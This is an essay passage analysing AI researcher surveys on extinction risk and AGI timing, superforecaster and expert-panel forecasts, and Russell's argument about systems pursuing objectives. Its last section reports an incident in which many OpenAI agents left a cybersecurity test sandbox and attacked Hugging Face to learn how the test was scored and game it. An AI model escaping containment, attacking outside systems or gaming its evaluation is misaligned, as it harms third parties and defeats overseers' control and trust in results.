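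The median on the broad extinction question doubled between 2023 and 2024, but the mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. Answers cluster at round numbers, and 47% of those who saw this question in 2023 had already given at least 10%, so the median was close to moving up to the next common answer. Across all three versions of the question, the share giving at least 10% rose from 46.5% in 2023, weighted by the number of people who answered each version, to 51% of the 1,489 people who answered in 2024. A change of mind by about one researcher in twenty was therefore enough to double the median.

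The rise may still be real. If about half of the 1,489 respondents saw the broad question, as in 2023, the two-point increase in the mean is roughly twice its standard error. But respondents are better described as somewhat more worried than as twice as worried. The claim that half of AI researchers see at least a 10% chance of extinction or disempowerment overstated the 2022 answers to the broad question but fits the 2024 answers fairly well, if "AI researchers" means those who replied.

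Respondents disagreed as widely as ever. Richard Hanania, a political commentator, noticed that a quarter of them put the chance at 1% or less and another quarter at 25% or more. In *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, he concluded that the field could not agree on anything and asked what a non-expert should do with such numbers. One of his readers replied that chances of 2% and 17% call for much the same response, which is to try to make them far smaller. That holds for precautions that require little sacrifice, but whether larger sacrifices are justified still depends on which number is closer to the truth.

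Opinion on the pace of progress had shifted slightly. Faster and slower progress now each had 34% support, and support for "much slower" had grown from 5% to 9%. Most respondents again feared false information (83%) and manipulation of public opinion (77%). Fewer than half were substantially or extremely concerned about powerful AI systems with the wrong goals.

The survey's 10% response rate leaves even more room for non-response bias than its predecessors had. Its organisers also think it probably includes too few people from the leading AI companies, which publish less than they used to at the venues on the list. The answers confirm that the 2023 shift in timing lasted and went further, but they were 21 months old by September 2026 and came from researchers who had seen none of the systems of 2025 and 2026.

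### Different people, different questions

Some of the missing company researchers have given their views publicly. In September 2026 the non-profit Palisade Research published interviews with 12 people who work or have worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, a Czech report on the series, quotes Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, comparing humanity's chance of extinction to a coin toss. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind puts the chance at 10% or more, which he calls absurdly high.

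These estimates are at or above the survey's median, but Palisade acknowledges that it found its speakers through its own contacts, that members of safety teams are overrepresented, and that those who agreed to take part were mainly people with something to say. The series has the same weakness as the lists of quotations from 2015 and cannot show whether researchers inside the companies are more worried than those outside.

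Superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, gave much lower figures than AI researchers did. In a 2022 study by Ezra Karger and others, which Grace and colleagues summarise, 88 superforecasters put the median chance that AI would drive humanity extinct by 2100 at 0.38%, while AI experts put it at 3%. The closest figure from the AI Impacts surveys is a median of 5% for the next 100 years. That figure covers disempowerment as well as extinction, which could explain why it is higher than the experts' 3%, but is much less likely to explain why it is about 13 times the superforecasters' figure. However, superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that resolve within a year or two, and nobody has a record on questions like this one.

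The Forecasting Research Institute, where Karger works, now runs a standing panel of experts and superforecasters and scores their predictions as the outcomes become known. In late spring 2026 it asked the panel about an AI catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of the world's population, according to a Bloomberg article published in Greek by Insider.gr. The article concluded that AI would probably not kill everyone but that the odds remained disturbingly high. A tenth of the population is a much lower threshold than extinction, so the panel's answers cannot directly confirm or contradict the figures from AI Impacts.

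On timing, the panel is more cautious than the conference authors. In June 2026 the institute reported that its median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If it does arrive by then, the median expert's date is 2050. Leaving out the "if" pushes the date back. For an overall chance of 50%, the conditional chance must reach

0.5 / 0.8 = 62.5%,

which happens some time after 2050. The panel's AGI must beat all but the best tenth of professionals, though only in occupations that are mainly not physical. That is an easier target than HLMI, which the 2024 respondents expected by 2042, and yet the panel's date is later. The institute itself has said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert substantially underestimates progress. This is the same direction in which the 2016 respondents went wrong on essays and mathematics.

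According to Portfolio, the public expected less progress than the panel's experts on 71% of the questions. The experts thought generative AI would assist with 18% of American working hours by 2030, while the public's median forecast was 10%. But the median expert expected considerably less progress than the heads of the leading AI companies do.

Extreme risks seem more prominent when a survey asks about them. Portfolio describes a study of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern in response to an open-ended question. This does not conflict with the AI Impacts results, because a person can give extinction a 10% chance when asked and still think first of deepfakes or lost jobs. But it suggests that those results don't show what researchers worry about from day to day. In 2023 The Generation Lab asked 216 computer science professors where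 "we will land with AI in the end", and 72% were somewhat or extremely optimistic, while 17% were pessimistic. The 72% is close to the 68% of conference authors who thought good outcomes more likely than bad.

### Russell's problem outside the questionnaire

Events in 2026 have also tested one opinion from the first conference survey, in 2016. Russell had claimed that a capable system will pursue the objective it has and acquire whatever helps it do so, regardless of what its makers intended. In the survey, 11% of respondents said this was not a real problem, and some of those who commented thought outsiders were wrong to imagine AI going outside its programming.

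In July 2026 a group of OpenAI's agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, left the isolated environment of a cybersecurity test and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI invited two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate. According to SMARTmania, they found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. The agents' main aim was to learn how the test was scored so that they could game it.

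This fairly closely matches the argument in the questionnaire. The agents were trying to get a good score, nobody had told them to break into another company to get it, and their objective left out that company's security. The systems involved were well short of HLMI, which most respondents had assumed was decades away when they judged that work on the problem could wait. The attack did far less damage than the worst case in the five-outcome question, so it doesn't show whether 5% or 10% is the more accurate estimate. The AI Impacts surveys can't yet show whether it changed any minds, because their latest answers date from a year and a half before it.
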